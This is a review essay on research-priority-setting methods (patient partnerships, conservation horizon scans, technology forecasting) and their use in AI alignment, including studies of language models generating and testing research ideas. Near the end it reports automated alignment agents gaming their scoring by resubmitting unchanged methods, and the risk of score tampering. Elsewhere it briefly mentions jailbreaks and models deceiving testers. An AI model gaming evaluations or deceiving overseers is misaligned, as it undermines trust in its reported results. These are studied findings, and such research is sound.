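A partnership on patient safety in primary care received 443 questions from 237 people, and one on bipolar disorder received 14,398 from 3,285. The guidebook puts a good range of contributors ahead of a large number, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose one person in 500 would raise a particular question. A survey of 300 people chosen at random has a 45% chance of collecting it, and a survey of 1,000 has an 86% chance. But if one in 20 people in a particular profession would raise it, 60 responses from that profession give a 95% chance.

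### How the choice of contributors affects the questions

In *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) compared what the partnerships asked for with what researchers were testing. They classified the 126 treatments mentioned in 149 priorities from the first 14 partnerships, which were completed between 2007 and 2013. They also classified the treatments in a random sample of 1,682 studies, mostly clinical trials, that were registered between 2003 and 2012 and recruiting in Britain. Drugs, including vaccines, made up 18% of the treatments in the partnerships' priorities, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. A broad group that included education, psychological therapy, exercise and diet made up 59% of the treatments in the priorities and under 3% of those in commercial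 trials.

The commercial figure is unsurprising, since drug companies test what they can sell. The gap between 18% and 37% is more informative because non-commercial researchers don't have that motive. Some of the gap may reflect the choice of illnesses, since the partnerships dealt with conditions such as tinnitus, pressure ulcers and cleft lip, while the trials covered all of medicine. The trial registry may also miss research on non-drug treatments that uses methods other than trials. But Crowe and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, published in 2000, that avoids the first problem by looking only at osteoarthritis of the knee. It found that patients and clinicians had little enthusiasm for drug trials, which made up the vast majority of published studies of treatments for the condition.

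These comparisons can't show what a single exercise would have produced with different participants. A randomised trial gives better evidence of this. *Diabetes-related research priorities of people with type 1 and type 2 diabetes* reports that the trial found involving patients can change priorities for improving healthcare and bring patients and physicians closer to agreement. The participants were choosing improvements to care rather than research questions, but the two tasks are similar.

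Breathing exercises for asthma are the best-known example from the partnerships. The asthma partnership, the first to finish, found strong support among patients for research on them. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group of respiratory researchers, said that without the partnership nobody would have realised the subject had so much enthusiastic support. A funder then paid for a randomised trial. Holgate's remark is about the level of support, so the case shows that researchers had underestimated how much people wanted an answer, but not that the question was new to researchers. An open survey may be better at correcting that kind of mistake than at finding questions nobody has thought of.

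A Dutch partnership on juvenile arthritis received few survey responses from children under 15, so the organisers held focus groups with 10- to 13-year-olds, which produced about 90 more questions. A year later, more children of that age chose their own top five. At the final workshop, one question had dropped out of the top ten, and a major argument for putting it back was that the children had ranked it first. That argument was possible only because the organisers had counted the children's votes separately. The children's top two questions both made the final list.

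Reaching a wide range of people is hard even for organisers who try. In *Setting the top 10 priorities for obesity and weight-related research (POWeR)*, Butler, Astbury and colleagues (2022) adapted the James Lind procedure to include researchers, policymakers and the general public. They offered a prize draw and aimed Facebook adverts at men. Of the 278 people who answered the first survey, 76% were women, 80% had a degree, and only one identified as a policymaker or commissioner of health services. Meetings have the same difficulty. *Does funded research reflect the priorities of people living with type 1 diabetes?* reports that the people who came to 15 question-generating workshops in south-west England were typically retired and white.

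### Open or prompted questions

A narrow prompt saves work later but can exclude people. The type 1 diabetes partnership asked for questions about treatments and received 1,143 from 583 people. *Missed opportunities for impact in patient and carer involvement* (Snow, Crocker and Crowe, 2015) reports that the organisers rejected 249 of them at the first stage, mostly because they were not about treatment. Among patients and carers, 36% had at least one question rejected, compared with 17% of other respondents. Many of the rejected questions were about the cause, prevention or cure of the disease.

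The steering group had no patient representatives at that early stage. Patients and carers noticed at the final workshop that no questions about a cure remained, and the partnership put one back but narrowed it to whether stem cell therapy works. Organisers of an alignment exercise could easily repeat this mistake by accepting only questions that someone could test on current models. They would probably then reject more submissions from philosophers, lawyers and the public than from machine-learning researchers.

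Another approach is to ask people about problems and leave the research questions for later. In *UK general practice service delivery research priorities*, Abrams and Blake (2023) asked 93 staff at doctors' surgeries what was working well, where they met challenges and what they would fix if they had the resources. They treated no answer as out of scope, and sorted the challenges and solutions into 20 themes. A quick search found no recent reviews on five of the themes, including the volume of work and the unfunded tasks that hospitals pass to surgeries. Both of those themes reached the top ten.

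But asking about problems moves much of the work from the contributors to the organisers. Abrams and Blake had to write the research questions themselves, with help from a steering group. Many of the themes were also very broad, such as "funding" and "overwhelming pressure". Staff at the final workshop could not rank the top ten because each problem was connected to the others. A compromise is to ask contributors for a problem and, optionally, the question they would like answered. Butler and colleagues asked people why each of their questions mattered, which later helped the team interpret unclear ones.

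### Individual submission before group discussion

In both procedures, people suggest questions separately before any workshop. Experiments on brainstorming provide good evidence for this order. In 1958 Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block had Yale students work on the same problems either alone or in groups of four. They then pooled the ideas of students who had worked alone, in sets of four, counting duplicates once. The pooled sets contained nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups produced.

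In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe tested why people produce fewer ideas in groups than alone. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms, and some could speak only when a signal showed that nobody else was talking. Those people produced at most about half as many ideas as people who could speak whenever they liked. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from waiting for a turn, during which people forget ideas or stop looking for new ones. Fear of criticism and leaving the effort to others seem to matter less.

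Discussion can still be useful after people have worked alone. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (2010), Karan Girotra, Christian Terwiesch and Karl Ulrich had students invent consumer products. Students who spent part of the time alone before meeting had more and better ideas than students who worked as a group throughout, and they were better at picking out their best. Building on other people's ideas, which brainstorming manuals recommend, did not produce better ideas.

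Thinking up products or solving puzzles needs less background knowledge than framing a research question, so the effect could be smaller for experts. Evidence from real exercises can't settle this yet. *Do We Need Systematic Reviews of Research Priority Setting?* notes that there are too few evaluations to compare, for example, the impact of meetings with that of surveys. Still, collecting questions privately takes little effort and protects people who wouldn't raise an awkward question in front of their employer.

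### Broad questions and merged submissions

Sutherland and colleagues observed that participants like to merge or expand questions, and that broader questions attract more support but are less useful to researchers and policymakers. Suppose that 20 people have one vote each. Six choose a question about how to shut down AI agents whose operator has gone out of business. The other 14 split five, five and four between three questions about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The question about abandoned agents comes first. If the organisers merge the other three into "How can developers prevent jailbreaks?" and nobody changes their mind, the merged question wins by 14 votes to six.

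Merging can also remove what was unusual about a submission. Someone might ask how a jailbreak spreads between agents that share a memory. An information specialist in a hurry would group this with the other jailbreak questions, and the detail about shared memory would be lost. In the obesity exercise, Butler and colleagues condensed 743 submissions into 149 questions, or about five submissions each. As an example, they say they would combine a question about whether there are medications to treat obesity with others into one about effectiveness, safety, tolerability and cost. Before the workshop, they also let participants argue for ten questions that had missed the shortlist, but more than ten people had asked each of these, so a question from only one person could not be reconsidered this way.

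Some merging is unavoidable, since nobody can rank 14,398 questions. The James Lind Alliance warns that too many specific questions can be hard to prioritise and may split support for an important theme, while very broad ones are hard for researchers to interpret. The partnerships seem to err towards broad questions. Staley and colleagues found that people often had to do more work after the top ten were chosen to turn broad topics into research questions.

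Organisers can limit the damage in several ways. Sutherland and colleagues suggest tying each question to a level of effort, such as what one funded team could reasonably answer. Sutherland, Robinson and colleagues (2022) went further in *Creating testable questions in practical conservation* and looked for questions that people could test without a major research project. This keeps questions narrow, but would exclude the large theoretical problems in alignment. The James Lind guidebook recommends giving every submission a reference number, so anyone can trace a merged question back to the original words. Organisers looking for neglected questions could also have a second person read every question that only one person submitted, and keep separate any that would lose their point if merged.

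The guidebook allows partnerships to stop analysing responses when no new themes are appearing. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what most people are worried about, but a search for neglected questions needs more caution. A rare question may well be in the unread responses, and someone looking for themes might not recognise it as new even if they read it.

### Who would contribute in alignment

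Several groups deal with AI failures directly, much as patients and clinicians deal with illness. The prompts below are based on the James Lind Alliance's request that people describe moments of doubt.

| Contributors | What they know at first hand | A possible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Odd results that their tests can't explain | Which recent result did you not know how to interpret? |
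| Incident responders | How systems fail in real use, and what the logs leave out | What did you need to know during an incident and couldn't find out? |
| People who deploy models | Safeguards that are missing, costly or easy to get round | Which safety decision did you have to guess at? |
| Affected users, and other people whom a system's decisions affect | Harm, confusion and complaints that went nowhere | What happened that you would like someone to investigate? |
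| Researchers from other disciplines | Problems that their own field has met before | What do alignment researchers seem to take for granted? |

Evaluators and incident responders are the closest counterparts to clinicians, since they have to act before anyone knows the right answer. They may also know about recent problems before anyone publishes on them. People who deploy models could help with the question of what safeguards businesses add to the models they build on, which Strauss and colleagues found almost unstudied.

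Affected users resemble patients, but they have less in common. People with asthma share a condition, and a charity can often reach them. Someone who got dangerous advice from a chatbot and someone whose job application was rejected by a model may have only the technology in common, and the second may not know that a model was involved. To reach affected users, an organiser would have to go through consumer groups, trade unions and complaint services.

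James Lind partnerships are for patients, carers and health and social care professionals, so they have no obvious counterpart to researchers from other disciplines. That limit makes sense there because the partnerships exist to counter researchers' preferences. Alignment would lose too much by leaving researchers out, since many evaluators are researchers themselves. It would be better to accept questions from everyone, record which group each question came from, and have each group rank the questions separately before combining the lists, as the Dutch arthritis partnership did with the children who took part. A question that only incident responders rank highly would deserve a closer look.

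Some people may refuse to contribute. A partnership on chronic Lyme disease, whose cause and treatment are contested, could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group, and some of these researchers seemed to think the partnership should not exist. AI companies' staff have other reasons to hold back, such as confidentiality agreements and fear of legal liability. An anonymous form that asks for the question without details of the incident behind it would remove part of the risk. Many questions from businesses that deploy models will be about making a product reliable. Some of those will matter for safety, but an exercise that collects questions mainly from businesses could produce a list about customer service.

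The analogy with patients fails for some of the harms that alignment researchers fear most. Nobody has lived through a permanent loss of human control over AI, so nobody can say from experience which questions about it they wish had been answered. Experience can mislead even about present harms. Unlike patients, who usually know they are in pain, people don't know when a model has successfully deceived them. Users in a survey will therefore report rude or obviously wrong answers more often than subtle manipulation, even if manipulation does more damage.

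Researchers who prepare for outbreaks of dangerous pathogens have a milder version of this problem. They must set priorities for epidemics that have not happened yet, but they can draw on past ones, whereas alignment researchers have no past case of losing control to a superhuman system. *Research prioritisation in preparedness for and response to outbreaks of high-consequence pathogens* reviewed 125 publications, of which 97 described how they identified priorities. Of those 97, 44 used only consultation and 24 used only a synthesis of the literature.

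For such harms, an organiser has to rely on people who have seen something similar on a smaller scale. Evaluators have watched models try to deceive testers in simulations, and nuclear safety engineers know how operators behave when an alarm might be false. Written scenarios could help other contributors imagine what they would need to know, although Sutherland and colleagues say only that the idea might merit further consideration. A separate call for these questions, with its own contributors and places on the shortlist, would be sensible because people voting on a combined list would have to compare harms they had recently dealt with to harms they could only imagine.

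## Scanning for issues that few people have noticed

People cannot report problems they have not yet encountered, so finding those problems takes a different procedure, such as a horizon scan, in which issues are chosen for novelty as well as importance. An issue that worries everybody will probably rank high on a priority list, but it may be left out of a horizon scan because it is already well known.

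For example, participants in the latest annual conservation scan, which William Sutherland also organises, submitted six issues about recent shifts in governments' funding. The organisers excluded all six. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues explain in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* that these changes were already happening and widely discussed. They clearly thought the cuts mattered, since they devote a paragraph of the same article to the likely effects.

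A scan also produces issues, which are less precise than research questions. The 2026 list, for example, includes the plastic fibre-optic cable that military drones trail behind them and leave on the ground, perhaps 2,900 km per kilometre of front line in Ukraine. Someone still has to turn this issue into a question, such as how many birds the cable kills.

The idea for the scans came from an issue that conservationists had missed. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon, in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harms, which became apparent only much later. They think conservationists could have foreseen the issue if anyone had been looking.

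### The conservation scan, step by step

The 26 participants in the 2026 scan were scientists, practitioners and policymakers. They drew on their own research and asked an estimated 700 people for ideas by email, on social media and in conversation. In *A horizon scan of emerging global biological conservation issues for 2020*, Sutherland, Dias and colleagues report that participants in that earlier scan even noted issues from conversations they had overheard. Each participant in the 2026 scan then submitted two to five issues, for a total of 96. The organisers removed the six about funding and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88.

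Participants privately gave each of the 88 issues a single score from 1 to 1,000 that combined its novelty and its potential impact on biodiversity over the next five to ten years. Because people tire as they work through a long list, the organisers randomly assigned each participant one of three orderings. They converted each person's scores to ranks, so someone who scores everything around 900 has no more influence than someone who scores everything around 200. They then compared issues by median rank, which a single enthusiast can't shift very far. One weakness is that the combined score doesn't show whether an issue scored low because it is trivial or because it is already well known, which an organiser looking for neglected questions would want to know.

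Next, three of the high-ranking issues were judged too well known because more than 55% of participants had already heard of them. Participants could argue for keeping these issues or for bringing back a lower-ranked one, and one issue was saved this way. The previous year's procedure was a little less strict. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues describe asking whoever had submitted a familiar issue to write a sentence on what was new about it.

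That left 35 issues for closer study. Each participant looked into four or five issues submitted by others, so on average at least three people checked each issue before the workshop. In the 2020 scan, the people checking a topic were unlikely to be experts on it. They gathered evidence on how new and how likely it was, how large its effects might be, and whether it was relevant to conservation. Non-specialists are less likely than specialists to overrate a topic or forget that outsiders have never heard of it, but they may miss a technical flaw that an expert would spot immediately.

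At the workshop in September 2025, participants discussed the issues one at a time and scored each one again right after discussing it. The organisers revealed the 15 issues with the best median ranks only after the last discussion. People outside the panel had suggested at least five of the 15, including the drone cables and the effect of appetite-suppressing drugs on land use, so asking hundreds of people was worthwhile. The organisers also discovered that participants had used generative AI to prepare two issues. They gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final list.

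Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget for all this at only £9,000, which presumably leaves out the participants' time. They advise participants to submit specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, because vague issues are hard to respond to and many people will already have heard of them. They also say it is difficult to find people who understand the wide range of new technologies, and an alignment scan might have the same problem.

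### What became of the first scan's topics

*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the 15 topics from the first scan. It traced each topic through the scientific literature and the news media, and examined how far 12 conservation organisations were aware of it and working on it.

| Outcome after ten years | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
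| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five topics with widespread effects included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and environmental uses of mobile sensors. The share of the 12 organisations working on a topic rose for nine topics and fell for six. The review also found little evidence that the topics participants identified over ten years of scans were related to their expertise. This is reassuring, since panel members could easily end up competing to promote their own specialities.

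The hit rate, or the share of listed topics that turned out to matter, was 11 out of 15 (73%) counting moderate effects and 5 out of 15 (33%) excluding them. With so few topics, neither figure is precise. Even if the 15 were a random sample of what such panels choose, 11 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 89%.

The miss rate is the share of issues that came to matter but were not on the list. Nobody has counted the missed issues for conservation. If 22 new issues became important during the decade, the scan missed half of them, and if 110 did, it missed 90%. The hit rate would be 73% in both cases, so an organiser can't use it to judge whether the panel will miss the next issue like biofuels.

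The reviewers had no comparison group either. If the candidates that the panel rejected in 2009 later did as well as the 15 it chose, the scoring and discussion added nothing. The organisers of the 2026 scan could fairly easily test whether their own scoring and discussion helped by keeping the full list of 88 candidates and, in 2036, asking outsiders to grade them without revealing which ones were chosen.

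Outsiders would help with the grading too. Eight of the review's nine authors had also co-written the original scan, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, and deciding whether an effect is moderate or low takes a lot of judgment. Sutherland and Ockendon summarize the results by saying that "almost all" of the issues had grown in importance, which is generous given that three of the 15 had not emerged.

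The 2026 article's look back at the 2016 scan shows how loose such grading can be. *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016* (Ockendon, Broad and colleagues, 2015) listed fifteen issues, and the 2026 article revisits six of them. One is artificial superintelligence, which the article says has developed rapidly. But its evidence is that conservationists now use AI to identify species and process images and sound, which is a much more modest development than superintelligence.

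Another of the six was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans it for at least 16 years. An accuracy test might count that warning as a false alarm, although it may have been the most useful kind of warning. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can determine whether listing an issue changed what happened next. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues that scans are meant to improve preparedness rather than accuracy. That defence is fair, but it also needs evidence, such as an organisation that changed its plans because of a scan.

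### Better evidence from health technology

Health services run scans to get early warning of new drugs, devices and tests. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated the main British system, the National Horizon Scanning Centre, as if it were a medical test. It compared the Centre's predictions of which technologies would have an impact with experts' opinions three to five years later. This was the first published quantitative evaluation of such a system. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the study's percentages.

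| | Had an impact | Had little impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre predicted an impact | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Centre did not | 2 | 83 | 85 |

Of the 35 technologies that the centre picked out, 5 had an impact, a hit rate of 14%. It missed 2 of the 7 technologies that had an impact, a miss rate of 29%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anything from 8% to 64%. Most of the warnings were false alarms, but the predictions were still informative, because a technology that the centre picked out was about six times as likely to have an impact as one that it passed over (14% against about 2%).

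The conservation scan's 73% and the British study's 14% are hardly comparable. Only about 6% of the technologies in the British study had an impact, so even a good forecaster would have raised many false alarms. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for conservation. If 70% of plausible conservation issues have at least a moderate effect within ten years, a panel could reach a hit rate of about 70% by choosing among them at random.

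Simpson and colleagues caution that the centre's warnings may have reduced the impact it predicted, since it existed partly to help control the spread of new technologies, and that the experts who judged the outcomes may have been wrong. The miss rate is also probably too low, because the centre made no predictions about technologies it never came across.

Evidence from other countries is weaker. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) examined 338 technologies that a national scanning programme in Spain had identified between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of those from the programme's main sources, 31% had later received a full assessment, in each case three years after the programme identified the technology. That is a useful lead, but a full assessment shows only that an agency thought the technology worth examining, and the scan itself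 may have prompted the assessment.

*PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) found that 70% of 20 technologies that Singapore's agency had assessed in depth belonged to fields on a Canadian agency's list of top trends. This figure measures agreement between the agencies, and two agencies that read the same journals and talk to the same manufacturers may well agree but may also miss the same things.

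Researchers could extend the evidence by checking whether old forecasts came true. *Past speculations of future health technologies* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2017) already classifies the technologies that 15 studies predicted between 1986 and 2010. Future scans would be easier to check if organisers published their candidate issues and selection rules in a standard form, but *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that there is no standard guidance on what to report.

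### Japan's technology surveys

Japan has the longest record of technology foresight. About every five years since 1971, its government has asked a large group of experts to predict when particular technologies will arrive over roughly the next 30 years. The surveys use the Delphi method, with two rounds of questionnaires. The fifth, published in 1992, covered 1,149 topics and received 2,385 responses.

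Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part. Panels of experts made these judgments for the ninth survey. They did not compare the predicted dates with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had arrived. So the 70% means that the technology appeared, even if it was many years late. (The experts in 1992 expected an HIV vaccine by 2003, and it was among the failures.)

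The realization rates also include many topics that came true only partly. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), from the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), gives the status of topics about 20 years after each survey. The share that had fully come true fell from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth. Another 58% of the fifth survey's topics had come true in part.

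The institute later graded 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys for *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023). Its staff searched press releases and news reports, sent doubtful cases to a network of experts, and had people with foresight experience make the final decisions. Again, about 70% of the topics were judged to have been at least partly realized. This procedure is more thorough than asking a single panel for its opinion, but the government institute that runs the surveys commissioned it.

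These surveys are better evidence of whether experts' expectations come true than of whether anyone noticed the unexpected. For example, shortly before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts answering the sixth survey predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015. Yokoo points out that a median can hide a minority who see a breakthrough coming. An organiser who wants early warnings should publish the whole spread of answers and ask the outliers for their reasons. Experiments on Delphi panels suggest other ways the group's view can suppress a minority's.

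Washida and Yahata (2020) compared scenarios from horizon scanning with conventional ones in *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios*. They showed 262 members of the public 20 old scenarios of Japanese society and asked how far each had become reality by 2019. The scenarios from horizon scanning scored significantly higher, with a predictive value of just over 40%.

However, the comparison favoured scanning in several ways. Eight of the scanning scenarios came from work on which Washida was the lead author. Three of the conventional scenarios described Japan in about 2025, so they still had six years to come true. Their authors had also meant them more as goals for technology policy than as predictions. Washida and Yahata left out another conventional scenario because it had already come true when it was published. The study is worth repeating with scenarios that someone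 else selects.

### Scans of bioengineering and AI

Bioengineering resembles AI more than conservation does, because a laboratory result can change the risks within months. Researchers linked to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk have adapted Sutherland's method for it. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), Bonnie Wintle, Christian Boehm and colleagues cut 70 candidates to 20 that they judged to be emerging, potentially global in impact and little known outside the field. Luke Kemp and colleagues repeated the exercise with 38 participants in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*. The two scans show that a panel can run the procedure in a fast-moving technical field, though the lists alone don't show that it picks the right issues. For AI, the three-year gap between scans would be far too long.

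*AI-enabled future crime* (2020) describes a related exercise by Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London. They collected examples of how criminals might use AI, then held a two-day workshop with people from universities, the police, defence, government and business. The participants rated 18 types of crime for harm, criminal profit, achievability and how hard the crime would be to defeat. They did not rate novelty, so a familiar threat could score as highly as a new one, and fake audio and video were rated among the most worrying. The result is closer to a priority list than a horizon scan. Alignment researchers could gather examples in the same way, but would also need to ask participants whether they had already heard of each one.

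### Scanning a field that changes within months

The conservation panel meets once a year and looks five to ten years ahead. In alignment, AI control became a funding priority within about a year, so an annual scan could easily have listed it only after funders had found it.

Scanning every quarter need not require much more scoring. In the 2026 conservation scan, 26 people scored 88 issues in the first round, making nearly 2,300 judgments, and four rounds of 22 issues would require the same number. Meetings are harder to fit in, so a panel might score online every quarter and hold a full workshop once or twice a year. A horizon of one or two years for most issues would let organisers measure their hit rate while they still remember why they chose each issue. A quarterly panel might follow the news, but reserving one round a year for slower problems, such as how institutions come to depend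 on AI, would offset this.

The sources would have to change too. In the Spanish programme, industry, the biomedical press and a database of medical papers each supplied between a fifth and a quarter of the technologies. Published papers are a late source for AI, since a company may know about a behaviour for months before anyone writes it up. Earlier signs include incident reports, new product features, customer questions and test results that evaluators can't explain. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone suggest that experts identify in advance which milestones would warn of a larger change, and map how these depend on one another. A panel could then watch for particular events instead of reading everything. It should also record the source of each issue, as the Spanish programme does, and after a year or two stop using sources that have produced nothing.

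Deciding when to drop a topic is harder. The conservation scan removes issues it has already covered or that most participants know about, which suits a search for surprises. But a well-known issue can still receive little research. For example, many alignment researchers have heard of the risks from several AI systems interacting, yet Delaney and colleagues found no papers on them in their count of company research. If a scan for neglected questions drops an issue because it is familiar, the organisers should pass it to whoever is compiling the priority list.

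For issues that stay, *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* proposes that organisations review a scan's results together and that each states what would trigger a change in its response. Conservation groups had often ignored scans because the results were detached from their existing priorities, which the proposal is meant to address. For an alignment issue such as AI agents hiring people to do things the agents can't, the trigger for funding a study might be the first confirmed case outside a test. The panel could also set a review date and drop the issue if no new evidence has appeared by then.

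A lack of discussion alone is a poor reason to drop an issue for good, because the problem may become important only when models get cheaper or a new kind of product appears. In the British health study, only about 2% of the technologies that the centre passed over went on to have an impact, but they accounted for two of the seven that did. A panel would need very little time to keep rejected issues on file and score a few of them again each quarter.

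## Using language models to propose and screen questions

Frequent scans and open surveys produce a lot of material to read, and language models can read much of it cheaply. An organiser could use them to propose questions, group submitted questions, or search the literature for gaps.

Researchers were using machines to search for gaps before language models existed. Rudan and Sheikh date automated hypothesis generation to the work of Don Swanson, an American information scientist, in 1986. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Others had reported viscous blood and sticky platelets in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold. No paper had connected these findings until Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small trial published in 1989 found that it helped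 some patients.

This approach became known as literature-based discovery. If one set of papers links A to B and a separate set links B to C, a link between A and C may be worth testing. The method can produce a question that nobody has asked, but only if the links from A to B and from B to C have already been published.

### Research ideas before and after testing

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by a Stanford team, was the first large blind comparison of research ideas from experts and from a language model. The team recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing their source. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model's ideas came from a system that generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.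 Reviewers judged the model's ideas significantly more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the team randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an expert's idea (19 projects) or one from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 projects). The researchers could change experimental details but not the core method. Each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the results blind. The table gives mean scores out of 10.

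| | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on all four measures. They also ended lower than the experts' scores on all four, but with only 43 projects those differences were not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the first reviewers overrated the model's ideas more than the experts' ideas, but not that the experts had better ideas. Initial and final scores were mostly weakly correlated, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to end up less exciting than the others.

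The model is now more than two years old, and only six of the 43 projects were about safety. The fall in effectiveness may also matter less for priority setting, since a good question can be worth asking even if the proposed method fails. But the fall in novelty suggests that a panel may not be reliable at picking the most original questions from a model's list.

### Machine-generated priorities in health

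*Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* (Song, Adeloye and colleagues, 2024) compares ChatGPT-3.5's research priorities with those of an expert panel. The researchers used the CHNRI method to collect 163 ideas, which 42 experts scored. They also asked ChatGPT-3.5 to list the greatest research priorities in order, and it gave 14. They matched 13 of these to priorities in the experts' top 20, all except the economic and social impact of pandemics. Better surveillance ranked third on both lists.

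Song and colleagues matched the lists generously, however. ChatGPT put new kinds of vaccine first and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs second. They matched these to the experts' first choice, which was how to increase production of vaccines and medicines in low- and middle-income countries. That would need quite different research. ChatGPT also listed "Ethical Considerations", which is a heading rather than a question.

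*WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine* (Ahn, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between experts' and language models' priorities. Thirty-four experts scored 157 ideas, and their top choices included the effect of traditional medicines on blood sugar and the risks of combining herbal remedies with drugs in older patients. ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Grok 3 put more emphasis on policy, research capacity and health systems.

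The models' suggestions may have been vague because of the prompts. Each model got one sentence asking for worldwide priorities, whereas the experts in the WHO exercise were told to submit three to five ideas on critical gaps. Neither study had the experts score the models' suggestions, so nobody knows how they would have ranked. An organiser could find out by adding some model-written questions to the list, hiding the source from the scorers and comparing the scores.

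The choice of model also affects which questions are proposed. Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2026), in *Exploring variation in research priorities generated by AI tools*, asked five tools for 20 research priorities on treating each of four diseases. They matched each of one tool's top ten priorities to the closest of another tool's 20 and measured how similar the two were in meaning. Gemini's lists were the most similar to the other tools' lists. DeepSeek and Perplexity differed most. On Alzheimer's disease, DeepSeek proposed gene editing and drugs against particular proteins, while Perplexity proposed support for caregivers. The difference persisted three weeks later and with a reworded prompt.

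Garry and colleagues recommend Gemini to researchers who want a single tool, because its answers are the most representative. That is a reason not to rely on Gemini when looking for neglected questions. Their other suggestion, combining DeepSeek and Perplexity, suits that purpose better.

### AI systems that propose and run alignment research

In alignment research, AI systems now test ideas as well as propose them. Anthropic announced one such experiment in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a setup that stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. They measured the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means no better than the weak teacher and 1 means as good as a strong model trained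 on correct labels. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents also succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. This suggests that agents could help with questions experts neglect because they think them intractable, since agents can try a dismissed approach for much less than a researcher's salary. But when the team applied one of the best methods to a larger model with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

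In a second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). They also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 outside researchers who had published on at least one of the ten. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their scores.

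In both experiments, people chose the problem and the measure of success, and the agents chose only the method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark (a standard test). Many neglected questions are probably about such faults. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, people will need to spend more time deciding which problems deserve a test.

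Alignment research has a further difficulty because the AI systems doing it are the kind being studied. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns of misleading safety cases and points out that researchers can't directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, so they have to rely on proxies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. They warn that an agent that pursued reward more strongly might tamper with the scoring. These dangers mainly apply when AI systems answer questions rather than propose them. People can read a list of proposed questions and reject the bad ones, but they can't easily see what the list leaves out.

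### How similar the ideas are

The main worry about using models to find neglected questions is that they will emphasize the same things as the literature they learned from. The Stanford system showed an early sign of this, since only about 200 of its 4,000 rough ideas per topic remained after duplicates were removed.

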